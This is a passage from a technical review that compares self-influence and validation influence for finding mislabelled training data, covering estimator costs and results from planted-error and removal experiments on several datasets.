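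*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) applied Arnoldi iteration to this problem. The method keeps only the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. To find them, it repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, 200 times in the paper's experiments, and extracts the directions from the results. Each gradient then shrinks to 10 to 100 numbers, one for each direction. Self-influence is the sum of the squares of these numbers, with each square divided by the curvature in its direction.

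Validation influence uses products of two such lists. The lists are so short that even scoring all pairs separately takes little compute. With lists of 100 numbers, the 50 million pairs at the final checkpoint take about five billion multiplications, which is a small job for a GPU.

The drawback of Arnoldi is that it drops the low-curvature directions, from which isolated examples get much of their self-influence. Schioppa and colleagues argue that influence in those directions is unreliable anyway, because the estimated Hessian is noisy.

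The time needed to compute self-influence depends heavily on the estimator. On about 6,000 images of handwritten digits, using a network with 800,000 parameters, LiSSA took 4,900 seconds with only ten steps per solve, and TracIn took 42 seconds with ten checkpoints. Arnoldi took between 0.2 and 1.9 seconds, but only after 353 seconds of preparation, so TracIn was faster overall for a single ranking of a small dataset. Arnoldi's preparation is worthwhile on large datasets. For a translation model, it took 139 minutes, after which Arnoldi scored 2.2 million sentence pairs an hour.

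DataInf, one of the methods Tan and colleagues compare with their own, approximates the inverse Hessian without iterating. It approximates the Hessian by an average of simple matrices, one built from each training gradient, and uses the average of their inverses as the approximate inverse. Each of these inverses has a short formula, so applying the approximate inverse to a vector takes one product with each training gradient. Validation influence requires this once, for the average validation gradient, but self-influence requires it for each of the 50,000 training examples, or 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion products. Approximating the Hessian from a random sample of 1,000 training gradients would reduce this to 50 million.

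The table lists the work that each estimator needs in addition to the training gradients, which both scores require.

| Estimator | Done once for either score | Self-influence | Averaged validation influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | – | 250,000 squared lengths | 5,000 validation gradients; 250,000 products |
| LiSSA | – | 2.5 billion solver steps | 1,000 validation gradients; 50,000 solver steps; 50,000 products |
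| K-FAC | Estimate and invert A and S | 50,000 uses of the inverse | 1,000 validation gradients; 1 use of the inverse; 50,000 products |
| Arnoldi | 200 Hessian products | 50,000 short sums | 1,000 shortened gradients; 50,000 short products |
| DataInf | – | 2.5 billion products | 1,000 validation gradients; about 100,000 products |

### The timings of Tan and colleagues

Tan and colleagues timed several estimators on 12 million image-caption pairs, using only the last layer of the image part of the model. Diff-In is their own estimator, and Diff-In-F is a version of it that uses only the final checkpoint. TRAK and DVE-INF are other influence estimators.

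| Method | Hours for 12 million pairs |
|---|---|
| Diff-In-F | 3.22 |
| TRAK | 3.59 |
| EK-FAC | 4.14 |
| TracIn, 5 checkpoints | 15.94 |
| DVE-INF | 16.05 |
| Diff-In, 5 checkpoints | 16.22 |

These times are for influence on the average training loss. The paper does not time self-influence against validation influence, so we can't use them to check the claim that self-influence takes less computation. Influence on the training loss is computed much like averaged validation influence, since one average gradient serves every training example. The table does show that Diff-In took five times as long with five checkpoints as with one.

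Elsewhere the same paper gives much shorter times for the same 12 million pairs, 59.2 minutes for Diff-In and 10.2 minutes for Diff-In-F. The paper does not explain the difference, but the table may add up the hours of all 16 of the team's GPUs. Dividing 16.22 hours by 16 gives about 61 minutes, which is close to the shorter Diff-In time.

The formula for Diff-In also gives some reason to doubt the claim. At each checkpoint it includes the product g(m)ᵀ H g(z), where H is the Hessian on a random batch of 512 or 2,048 examples. For validation influence, one can compute H g(V) once per checkpoint and reuse it for every training example. For self-influence, H g(z) is different for each example, and on a full network each one requires another pass over the batch. The paper's own algorithm doesn't use this shortcut, because it computes H g(z) for every example for either score. With that algorithm,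 self-influence saves only the work of computing the validation gradients.

### The cost of trusted labels

At the speed that Schioppa and colleagues measured for TracIn, computing the 5,000 extra validation gradients would take about four seconds. Larger networks take longer, but the extra gradients are still only 2% of the total work.

Checking the labels takes much longer. The volunteers who checked RVL-CDIP averaged roughly 29,000 documents per person per year. At that pace, one person would need about two weeks to check 1,000 validation documents. Data that only experts can label, such as medical scans, would presumably cost more to check.

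A validation set may also need more than 1,000 examples. The 13 datasets that Zhang and colleagues used had between 97 and 5,561 validation examples, and in 11 of them the validation set was about an eighth the size of the training set. At that ratio, a training set of 50,000 examples would have a validation set of 6,250. The extra gradients for TracIn would rise from 2% to 12.5%, and one person would take about eleven weeks to check the labels at the RVL-CDIP pace.

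Checking the validation set also leaves less time to check the training set. Suppose a reviewer can check 10,000 examples. With self-influence, the reviewer can check the 10,000 highest-ranked training examples. With validation influence, the reviewer first checks 1,000 validation examples, which leaves 9,000 checks for the training set. The reviewer then catches as many training errors only if the top 9,000 examples by validation influence contain as many errors as the top 10,000 by self-influence.

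Many projects already have a validation set for choosing between models, so the only extra work is checking its labels. An unchecked set from the same source as the training data probably has a similar share of wrong labels, which can distort the ranking. At the error rate of RVL-CDIP, about 105 of 1,000 validation labels would be wrong. Developers need to check the set only once as long as the task stays the same, because they can reuse it for later models and new batches of training data.

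## Experiments that tested self-influence on planted label errors

Most tests of self-influence use planted label errors, as described in the first section. Researchers usually change 10% of the labels in a dataset whose labels are mostly correct. They know which labels they changed, so they don't have to inspect the data to find the errors.

When 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect ranking would put every error in the first 10% of the list. Several papers report finding 80% of the errors in the first 20%, four times as many as a random ranking would find on average.

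### The spam experiment

Koh and Liang used 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails from Enron1, a public collection of spam and ordinary email. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then simulated a reviewer who works down a ranking of the training emails and corrects each flipped label they reach. They compared three orderings: by self-influence, by training loss, and random. They repeated the experiment 40 times, flipping different emails each time.

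The simulated reviewer repaired the dataset with fewer checks when using self-influence than when using either alternative. The paper plots the results as curves without giving exact numbers, but the detection rates varied so little between repeats that the error bars are too small to see.

In logistic regression, self-influence can only improve on loss through the isolation factor, and it probably did so here because of rare words. If a flipped email contains words that few other emails use, the model can partly fit the wrong label by adjusting its weights for those words. Suppose the model gives that wrong label a probability of 50%, and gives the correct label of an ordinary borderline email 40%. Ranking by loss puts the correctly labeled email first, with 0.92 against 0.69. But if the rare words make the flipped email three times as isolated, self-influence puts it first, with 3 × 0.5²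 = 0.75 against 0.6² = 0.36.

Koh and Liang used self-influence in this experiment because they had no test data, so the experiment provides no evidence that it works better than validation influence. They did use test data in another experiment in the paper, where they trained a model to predict hospital readmission. The training data included only four children, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Koh and Liang computed the influence of every training example on one of those test cases. The four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.

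### TracIn on images

Pruthi and colleagues planted more plausible errors. They trained a model on the correct labels, then relabeled 10% of the training images with the incorrect class that this model scored highest. For example, a cat that looks a little like a dog would be labeled "dog". These errors should be harder to find than random ones, because a model trained without the mislabeled image would still give its wrong label some probability. Removing the image therefore raises the loss on it by less.

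The main test of TracIn used a ResNet-56 network and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. TracIn was computed from the last layer only, at every 30th checkpoint from the 30th to the 270th. It was compared with two other methods: influence functions, also limited to the last layer, with the inverse Hessian computed directly, and representer points, which refits the last layer and expresses each prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. TracIn found more than 80% of the errors in the first 20% of the ranking, while each of the other methods found less than 50%.

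Memorization probably explains much of this gap. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the corrupted training set, so it had learned at least 96% of the wrong labels. The influence function used only the final parameters, where memorized examples have very small gradients, while TracIn also used earlier checkpoints.

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues used a smaller network, with 240,000 parameters, and included all its layers. TracIn, using every 30th checkpoint starting from the 20th, again found more errors than the other methods, and a version that used every training step did slightly better. Memorization explains less of the difference here, because the network matched only 89.9% of the corrupted training labels. But the influence function was at another disadvantage, because the team had to approximate the inverse Hessian with a random compression, which sometimes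 failed to converge and gave noisy scores.

Influence functions did better in a later test. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) gave random labels to 10% of the images in a tenth of MNIST. It then computed self-influence with influence functions and with a related measure that removes an example's effect while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original. The related measure found over 80% of the errors in the first 20% of the ranking, and influence functions closely matched it. The only baseline was random order. The low scores from 2020 therefore probably reflect the particular networks and approximations tested rather than influence functions in general.

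### Measuring changes in loss directly

In *GEX*, Kim, Kim and Yang (2023) argued that the older estimators fail because they are quadratic in the gradients. Exact leave-one-out scores can form two groups, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels, but according to their analysis, quadratic scores form a single group in which the two kinds of label overlap.

Their method, GEX (Geometric Ensemble for sample eXplanation), avoids gradients when scoring examples. It continues training from the finished model to produce 32 slightly different copies, then measures how far the loss on each example has moved:

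GEX self-influence of z = average over the copies of (L(z, copy) − L(z, θ))²

A correctly labelled example with many similar neighbours keeps a low loss in every copy. Few other examples support a memorized wrong label, so small changes in the parameters can raise its loss sharply.

Kim and colleagues assigned random labels to 10% of the examples in several datasets and compared GEX with older estimators. They also included EL2N, which measures only the size of the model's error, calculated as the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. They averaged EL2N over five models after 20 passes through the data. The table gives the AUC, with the average precision in brackets. Average precision is the precision averaged over the positions in the ranking where errors appear, and it is about 10% for a random ranking.

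| Dataset | GEX | EL2N | TracIn, compressed gradients | Arnoldi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.99 (99.9) | 99.99 (99.9) | 97.2 (71.2) | 70.0 (19.9) |
| DBpedia (text, 14 classes) | 99.8 (97.8) | 99.6 (95.3) | 98.4 (79.3) | 98.5 (80.7) |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.7 (98.3) | 98.3 (95.8) | 89.6 (44.3) | 61.6 (17.1) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99.3 (96.1) | 96.4 (73.8) | 75.0 (21.6) | 77.2 (22.6) |
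| ImageNet (vision transformer) | 99.4 (95.2) | 87.3 (38.4) | 72.2 (15.1) | 74.0 (16.1) |

GEX found nearly all the errors, even on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, TracIn had an AUC of 89.6% but an average precision of only 44.3%, so a reviewer would still have to look at many correctly labeled examples.

To check the role of gradients, Kim and colleagues kept the same 32 copies but estimated each change in loss from the gradient instead of measuring it. The AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 64.1%. The number of copies mattered much less. GEX still had an AUC of 99.4% with only four.

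They also tested whether the scores could be used without a reviewer. An algorithm chose a cut-off from the distribution of each score, and they relabelled every example above it and retrained the model. On CIFAR-10, GEX raised test accuracy from 90.9% to 93.5%, compared with 95.8% for a model trained on clean labels. EL2N ranked the examples nearly as well, but relabelling with its automatic cut-off lowered accuracy to 89.4%. On MNIST, both scores raised accuracy by almost four points.

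*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* also measures actual changes in loss. Its method, Forward-INF, updates the trained model for a few steps to raise its loss on a target dataset, then records how much the loss on each training example changes. To find label errors, the paper uses the training set itself as the target. It calls the result self-influence, but the setup suggests that all the examples share one update. If so, the score measures how easily an example's loss changes when the whole model is disturbed, not the effect of removing that example.

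The paper tested Forward-INF on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images after giving 20% of them random labels. It reports that the first 300 images in Forward-INF's ranking included over 80% of the errors, while the influence function needed 1,500 images to find as many. A random ranking would have needed about 1,600.

The 80% figure for Forward-INF cannot be a share of all 400 changed labels, because that would mean 320 errors in the first 300 images. It is possible only if some of the random labels happened to be correct. With ten classes, about 40 would be expected to be correct, leaving 360 errors. 80% of those is 288, so on this reading almost all of the first 300 images were mislabelled.

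### Tests from 2025

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* multiplies each layer's contribution to the influence score by a learned weight, because some layers are more informative about influence than others. The true influences are unknown, so the method treats the highest-scoring examples as influential and adjusts the weights to make these examples stand out more from the rest. The paper trained two networks on 50,000 ImageNet images with 10% of the labels corrupted and ranked the images by normalized self-influence.

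| Network and estimator | AUC without weights | AUC with weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TracIn | 54.4 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-18, TRAK | 59.7 | 67.7 |
| ViT-B/16, TracIn | 71.3 | 83.6 |
| ViT-B/16, TRAK | 80.1 | 83.5 |

The weights helped in every case, but without them TracIn on ResNet-18 was barely better than guessing. One reason may be the small number of images per class. An even sample of 50,000 images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes contains only 50 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A correctly labelled image then has few similar images to support its label, so its self-influence may be as high as a mislabelled one's. GEX did far better on ImageNet in 2023, but with the full training set and a different network, so the results are not directly comparable.

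Zhu and Cangelosi changed 10% of the labels to random wrong classes and inspected between 10% and 50% of the ranking. They report detection rates only as curves and conclude that influence functions have potential for automatically finding mislabelled data. They also ranked the MNIST training set without planting any errors and judged 16 of the top 20 images mislabelled or ambiguous. This suggests that planted-error tests slightly understate precision, because flagging an example that was already mislabelled counts as a false alarm.

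### Self-influence against ranking by loss

Ranking by loss is the obvious alternative to self-influence because it needs no gradients, Hessian or extra models. Of these studies, only Koh and Liang's compared the two directly, and self-influence performed better. Zhu and Cangelosi describe self-influence as better grounded in theory than the size of the loss, but neither they nor Pruthi and colleagues compared the two.

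TracIn on the last layer is in fact close to a ranking by error. For a standard classifier, the gradient of the last layer's weights is the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the layer's inputs. Its squared length is therefore

(length of the error)² × (length of the inputs)²

The first factor is the square of what EL2N measures. TracIn sums this product over checkpoints, so on CIFAR-10 it ranked images largely by how wrong the network had been about them during training. A running average of the loss might have found most of the same label errors.

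Kim and colleagues' results support this explanation. EL2N, which contains no measure of influence, beat TracIn and Arnoldi on every dataset in the table. However, they measured EL2N earlier in training, after 20 passes through the data, before the network had had much time to memorize wrong labels. Arnoldi used the final model, and TracIn used checkpoints from the second half of training. A fairer test would compute loss and self-influence from the same checkpoints.

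GEX did as well as EL2N on MNIST and better on the other datasets, with the largest gain on ImageNet. But even GEX is close to a ranking by loss for examples that the model has memorized. If the loss on a wrong label is 0.01 in the trained model and 2 in one of the copies, that copy contributes 1.99² to the average, which is about 4, the same as its squared loss. So it is unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring influence and how much from measuring the loss after disturbing the model. Ranking the examples by their average loss over the same 32 copies would help settle this, but the paper does not include that comparison.

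In the spam experiment, self-influence was clearly better than final training loss at finding planted label errors, and the simple convex model made the influence estimates reliable. The neural network experiments support avoiding the fully trained model's gradients more strongly than they support choosing self-influence over loss.

### Artificial errors and the missing comparison

Random label changes are a relatively easy test. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, distinguish between crowded and sparse regions of the data. In a crowded region where nearly all the labels agree, an example with a different label is almost certainly mislabelled. In a sparse region with mixed labels, it is hard to tell an error from a rare but correct example. Most of the data are in crowded regions, so most random changes fall there,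 where many correctly labelled neighbours contradict them.

The label errors that Pruthi and colleagues planted are more realistic because they depend on what each image looks like, but they come from a model's mistakes rather than a person's. The simulated reviewer in these experiments is also unrealistically reliable. It recognizes every wrong label, whereas a real person may be unsure about the ambiguous examples that self-influence ranks highly.

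The standard design also leaves out validation influence, so it cannot show which score finds more errors. Jørgensen and colleagues ranked planted errors by their influence on misclassified test examples, but did not compare this with self-influence. An appendix to the GEX paper reports, in separate parts, how well each estimator finds errors by self-influence and by average influence on the test set, both with 30% of the labels corrupted. The table shows the AUCs.

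| Estimator | CIFAR-10, self-influence | CIFAR-10, test-set influence | CIFAR-100, self-influence | CIFAR-100, test-set influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEX | 99.7 | 86.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| TracIn, compressed gradients | 84.1 | 60.7 | 68.3 | 51.9 |
| Arnoldi | 57.3 | 77.6 | 69.3 | 53.6 |

Self-influence was clearly better than test-set influence with TracIn. With GEX, it was better on CIFAR-10 and equal on CIFAR-100. With Arnoldi, it was worse on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100. Fading may explain Arnoldi's CIFAR-10 result, since Arnoldi uses only the final model and memorization shrinks self-influence more than test-set influence. But fading would not explain why the order reverses on CIFAR-100.

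## Direct comparisons of the two scores

A fair comparison uses the same estimator, model and corrupted data for both scores. Tan and colleagues did this with planted errors and counted how many each score identified. Other researchers removed the examples each score ranked as most suspicious, retrained the model and measured its accuracy. Self-influence identified more of the planted errors, but neither score consistently led to higher accuracy than the other.

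### How Diff-In works

Diff-In, the estimator used in the planted-error test, compares two training runs, one with the example z and one without it. Only the run with z takes place. Both runs start from the same parameters, so the gap between their parameters starts at zero. At each step, each run moves its parameters by −η times its own average gradient, so the gap changes by −η times the difference between the two gradients. The sum of these changes over training is the effect of leaving z out.

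The two gradients differ for two reasons. The run without z lacks z's gradient, which itself changes as the parameters move. And once the runs have drifted apart, the other examples have different gradients in each. Multiplying a Hessian by a small shift in the parameters gives the resulting change in a gradient, so Diff-In expresses both effects as Hessian-gradient products:

change in the gap at step t ≈ −(t·η²/n) · (H_B g(z) + H_z g(B))

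Here B is a random batch of training examples, and H_B and H_z are the Hessians of the loss on the batch and on z. A fuller version sums such terms over all earlier steps. The factor t replaces that sum, on the assumption that every earlier step contributed as much as the current one. The influence of z on m is the change multiplied by the gradient on m, averaged over a few checkpoints, usually five.

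The products don't require the full Hessian. To compute H_B g(z), one shifts the parameters by a tiny amount along g(z), computes the batch gradient again, subtracts the old gradient and divides by the size of the shift.

Late in training, the batch gradient g(B) is close to zero, and Diff-In's self-influence at a checkpoint is then g(z)ᵀ H_B g(z), up to a constant factor. The influence function uses the inverse Hessian in place of H_B, and TracIn uses the plain dot product g(z)ᵀ g(z). The influence function therefore gives more weight to gradients in flat directions, where those of isolated examples tend to lie, while Diff-In gives more weight to gradients in directions of sharp curvature. This may make Diff-In less likely to flag an example just for being unusual, but the paper does not test that.

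The minus sign in the published formula makes late self-influence negative, but by the paper's definition it should be positive for a mislabelled example. It is therefore worth checking the sign before using the formula for ranking.

To test Diff-In's accuracy, Tan and colleagues retrained a network on CIFAR-100 without each of the 30 examples that a given method scored highest. Diff-In's estimates correlated at 0.75 with the true changes in validation loss, compared with 0.33 for the influence function. The paper does not report this check for self-influence.

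### Planted errors in four datasets

The main test used three image collections and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team corrupted 20% of the labels in each image collection and trained ResNets on the corrupted collections. In GSM8K, they replaced 20% of the answers with other numbers. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and computed influence from those parameters only. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each score found.

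| Dataset | Self-influence, top 20% | Validation influence, top 20% | Self-influence, top 30% | Validation influence, top 30% | Self-influence, top 50% | Validation influence, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4 | 84.3 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 98.2 | 96.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 88.2 | 87.9 | 98.0 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 53.6 | 47.2 | 58.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

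Self-influence found more errors than validation influence on every dataset at all six inspection levels in the paper, from 20% to 70% of the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, a reviewer who checked the top-ranked fifth would find 9,140 of the 10,000 errors with self-influence and 8,430 with validation influence. At that level, the number of inspected examples equals the number of errors, so the detection rate is also the precision.

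Some of the gaps between the two scores are very small. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so the 0.3-point gap at the 20% level is four or five wrong answers out of roughly 1,500. The results are averages of five runs, but the paper does not report how much the runs varied. Using ten checkpoints instead of three changed the GSM8K detection rate at the 30% level by 0.5 points, which is more than this gap.

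The choice of estimator mattered much more than the choice of score. For the other influence estimators, the team computed only self-influence. The top 20% of examples ranked by TracIn contained 79.5% of the errors on CIFAR-100, 76.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, 46.4% on ImageNet-1K and 78.4% on GSM8K, fewer in each case than Diff-In found with validation influence. The classical influence function found 42.2%, 21.1%, 19.1% and 67.2%, respectively. Its results on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-1K were close to the 20% expected from random selection.

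Since only Diff-In produced both scores, the test can't show whether self-influence is also better with TracIn or the influence function. In Kim and colleagues' appendix, which score did better depended on the estimator. Results for one estimator can also differ greatly between experiments. GEX ranked errors on ImageNet almost perfectly in that team's own test with a vision transformer, but found only 23.1% of them here with a ResNet-50.

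The paper leaves the detailed settings to a supplement, and its main text does not give the size or source of the validation set. A small validation set gives a noisy average gradient, which affects validation influence but not self-influence, so some of the gap could come from the validation set rather than the score. This matters most for ImageNet-1K, where a set of 1,000 images would contain an average of one per class.

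All the planted errors were wrong labels or wrong answers. The inputs were unchanged, so the test does not support the suggestion that self-influence is better for "outlier data". Myrtakis and colleagues tested several influence scores with one estimator and found that none could detect anomalies.

Removing every planted error raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.3% to 72.9% on ImageNet-1K, but the team did not retrain the models after removing the examples that each score flagged. If accuracy rose in proportion to the number of errors removed, self-influence's lead in the top 20% would add about 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on ImageNet-1K. This rough estimate ignores the correct examples that a developer would remove by mistake.

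### Influence on the whole training loss

Some papers measure influence on the whole training set instead of a validation set. This influence is the rise in the average loss over all the training data, including z, when the model is trained without z. Like self-influence, it needs no trusted data, but it is easy to confuse with validation influence because their formulas look alike.

If training reaches the lowest possible average loss, influence on the whole training loss cannot be negative, because no other parameters fit the training data better. In the earlier example with nine correct readings and a mistyped 20, removing the 20 raises the average training loss by 0.5, while removing a 9 raises it by about 0.02. A high value marks the error here, as with self-influence. When Tan and colleagues selected small training sets, however, they kept the examples with the highest values, a rule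 that would keep the 20.

The first-order estimate is useless at such a minimum. It multiplies each example's gradient by the average training gradient, which is zero there, so every example scores zero. With early stopping or a penalty on large parameters, the estimates depend on the remaining gradient.

*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) compares self-influence and validation influence as ways of finding examples that contradict a misleading pattern in the training data.

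### Looking for unusual gradients

In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the influence function, in which only the training example's own gradient differs from one example to the next. They also assume that harmful examples are a small minority, so they expect those examples to have unusual gradients. Their method computes each training example's gradient on the trained model, usually for the last layer only, and runs an ordinary outlier detector on the gradients. It then removes the flagged examples and retrains the model.

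They tried three detectors. An isolation forest builds many random trees, each of which splits the gradients at random values until each gradient is alone. Unusual gradients tend to be alone after only a few splits. The other two detectors apply a threshold to the length of the gradient, measured as either the sum of the absolute values of its entries (L1) or the ordinary length (L2). Ranking by TracIn self-influence at the final checkpoint gives the same order as ranking by L2 length, because self-influence uses the square of that length.

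The first test with a neural network used the "half moons" dataset, in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. It had 250 training points, 20 of them with flipped labels, and 100 test points. The prefix "Self" in a method's name means that it measures self-influence. Gradient Tracing is TracIn with only the final checkpoint. In this test, Gradient Tracing, the exact influence function, LiSSA and DataInf all measure influence on the whole training loss.

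| Method | Score | Detection accuracy | Test accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | – | 90 |
| Three confidence-based methods | Model's confidence in the label | 82 | 89 |
| Exact influence function | Whole training loss | 90 | 90 |
| Gradient Tracing | Whole training loss | 82 | 91 |
| LiSSA | Whole training loss | 82 | 91 |
| DataInf | Whole training loss | 82 | 91 |
| Self-LiSSA | Self-influence | 82 | 90 |
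| Self-DataInf | Self-influence | 90 | 87 |
| Isolation forest | Unusual gradient | 96 | 96 |
| Gradient length, L1 | Long gradient | 98 | 87 |
| Gradient length, L2 | Self-influence (TracIn) | 98 | 87 |

Detection accuracy here is the share of points that a method correctly classed as mislabelled or not. It is misleading when label errors are rare. A method that flagged nothing would still score 92%, because it would be right about the 230 correctly labelled points. That is higher than every method in the table except the three outlier detectors.

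A score of 82% means 45 mistakes, which is possible only if the method flagged at least 25 points. The paper does not give the number flagged in this test. If it was 25, then a method that scored 82% found none of the errors, one that scored 90% found ten, and one that scored 98% found all 20 and wrongly flagged five other points.

With LiSSA, DataInf, and TracIn at the final checkpoint, self-influence detected errors at least as well as influence on the whole training loss. But in all three cases, removing the points with high self-influence produced a less accurate model than removing the points chosen by the other score. With DataInf, self-influence had a detection accuracy of 90% and a test accuracy of 87%, compared with 82% and 91% for influence on the whole training loss. Gradient length detected the errors almost perfectly, but the retrained model was less accurate than one trained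 on all the data, including the errors.

These differences amount to only three or four test points, so chance may explain them. But a method can find errors well without improving the model. A few wrong labels may do little harm if many correct neighbours outweigh them. The correct points that a method removes by mistake may also be important. In half moons, correct points near the boundary between the crescents are likely to have long gradients, and the model needs them to learn where the boundary is.

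The two goals also call for different ways of handling the flagged examples. If a person checks each one and corrects the wrong labels, a false alarm only takes up the reviewer's time, so a high detection rate matters most. But automatic deletion removes good data with every false alarm.

### Removing examples with human labelling errors

Chhabra and colleagues also tested their method on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain the CIFAR images with labels from online workers. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The "aggregate" version uses the majority label (about 9% wrong), the "random" version uses one person's label (17% wrong), and the "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever anyone gave one (40% wrong). CIFAR-100N also has 40% wrong labels. For each method, the team removed 5% of the training images, retrained a ResNet-34 five times and measured its accuracy on correctly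 labelled test images.

| Method | Aggregate | Random | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| LiSSA, whole training loss | 91.49 | 90.05 | 83.38 | 60.48 |
| LiSSA, self-influence | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
| DataInf, whole training loss | 91.46 | 90.05 | 83.40 | 60.70 |
| DataInf, self-influence | 91.41 | 89.81 | 83.15 | 60.56 |
| Gradient Tracing, whole training loss | 91.47 | 89.98 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
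| Gradient length (L2), self-influence | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |

None of these methods computed influence on a validation set, so the table does not compare self-influence with validation influence. It does show that self-influence worked better with some estimators than others. The team repeated the CIFAR-10N test with removal rates from 2.5% to 12.5%, giving 15 comparisons per estimator. With LiSSA and DataInf, which use an inverse Hessian, self-influence gave lower accuracy than influence on the whole training loss in 27 of 30 comparisons. With the estimator that uses no Hessian, it gave higher accuracy in 11 of 15. One possible explanation is that the inverse Hessian raises the scores of isolated examples, so filtering with LiSSA or DataInf removes more rare but correctly labeled images.

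The experiment has no control that removes a random 5% of the images. On CIFAR-100N, removing 2,500 images can eliminate at most an eighth of the roughly 20,000 wrong labels, but every method raised accuracy by at least two points. A random control would show how much of that gain came from each method's choice of images.

An appendix describes a test in which the standard methods did use separate data. LiSSA, DataInf and Gradient Tracing measured influence on the test set itself. The task was to predict people's incomes from US census records, with training and test data from different years, different states or both. For example, the training data might come from California in 2014 and the test data from Michigan in 2018.

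Self-influence gave higher accuracy than influence on the test set in eight of nine matched comparisons, even though the latter had access to the data that determined its results. When both year and state differed, accuracy was 78.1% with Self-DataInf and 75.5% with DataInf. The results don't include a model trained on all the data, so it is unclear whether self-influence raised accuracy or influence on the test set lowered it. The team also didn't plant any errors, so the test provides little evidence about finding corrupted examples.

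### Gradient products with a validation set

*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares self-influence with validation influence. Its main score, called IP, is the inner product of an example's gradient and the summed validation gradient, both taken at the end of training. This is TracIn validation influence with a single checkpoint.

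One argument for leaving out the Hessian is that doing so barely changes the ranking of examples when the constant that researchers add to the Hessian's diagonal is much larger than the curvature. The inverse is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the influence function ranks examples in almost the same order as the gradient inner product (IP). With a small constant, the inverse may be unstable or may not exist.

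On a half-moons dataset with 200 training points and 20 flipped labels, IP clearly separated the wrong labels from the correct ones, while the influence function mixed them. Gradient Tracing, which uses the same kind of gradient product as IP, did poorly in the other half-moons test. The networks were not identical, but a likely reason IP did better is that it used separate data instead of the training set, whose average gradient is close to zero after training.

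The team also averaged IP over five slightly different copies of the model, made by dropout, which sets a small random share of the parameters to zero. This avoids training five separate models. They then repeated the experiment of removing 5% of the images and retraining a ResNet-34, and added Animal-10N, a dataset of animal photographs with natural labelling errors.

| Method | Aggregate | Random | Worst | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average |
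|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| IP, validation influence | 92.42 | 90.82 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
| TracIn at the final checkpoint, self-influence | 92.03 | 90.43 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 81.82 | 82.45 |
| LiSSA, validation influence | 92.13 | 90.98 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| LiSSA, self-influence | 91.91 | 90.66 | 85.73 | 61.56 | 81.23 | 82.22 |
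| IP ensemble, validation influence | 92.26 | 91.28 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |

Validation influence gave higher accuracy than self-influence in seven of the ten matched comparisons. Self-influence has the higher average accuracy both with LiSSA and without a Hessian, but validation influence would have the higher average in both cases if CIFAR-100N were excluded. With two other kinds of network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, self-influence was ahead in eight of twelve comparisons. Over all 22 comparisons, each score was ahead in 11.

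Influence cancellation may explain the CIFAR-100N result, because the average validation gradient combines 100 classes. The planted-error test gives this mixed support. Self-influence had a clear lead on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes), but almost no lead in the top 20% on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

Accuracy after removal is also an imprecise way to compare scores. On the aggregate version of CIFAR-10N, the IP ensemble gave 92.3% accuracy after removing 2.5% of the images and 92.4% after removing 10%. Most differences between the scores in the table are about as large as the variation between retraining runs. On the worst version, the starting accuracy was 85.7% here but 82.3% in Chhabra and colleagues' experiments, although both teams describe the same network and training settings. This 3.4-point gap is larger than any method's gain on that version in either paper.

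The IP ensemble has the highest average, but this does not show that validation influence is the better score, because Yang and colleagues did not build a similar ensemble for self-influence. On each of the four CIFAR datasets, the ensemble's accuracy and standard deviation were also identical to two decimal places at dropout rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. Dropping half of the parameters should change the gradients a great deal, and therefore change which images the method removes, so either the experiment did not really vary the dropout rate or the table contains a mistake.

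TracIn validation influence with several checkpoints averaged 80.07%, below both IP and the average without any removal. The paper's explanation is that an example can help at one stage of training and harm at another, so its contributions cancel in the sum. Contributions to TracIn self-influence cannot cancel, because each checkpoint adds a squared length. Extra checkpoints may therefore be safer for self-influence than for validation influence, although Diff-In found most of the planted errors with either score using several checkpoints.

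### A score between the two

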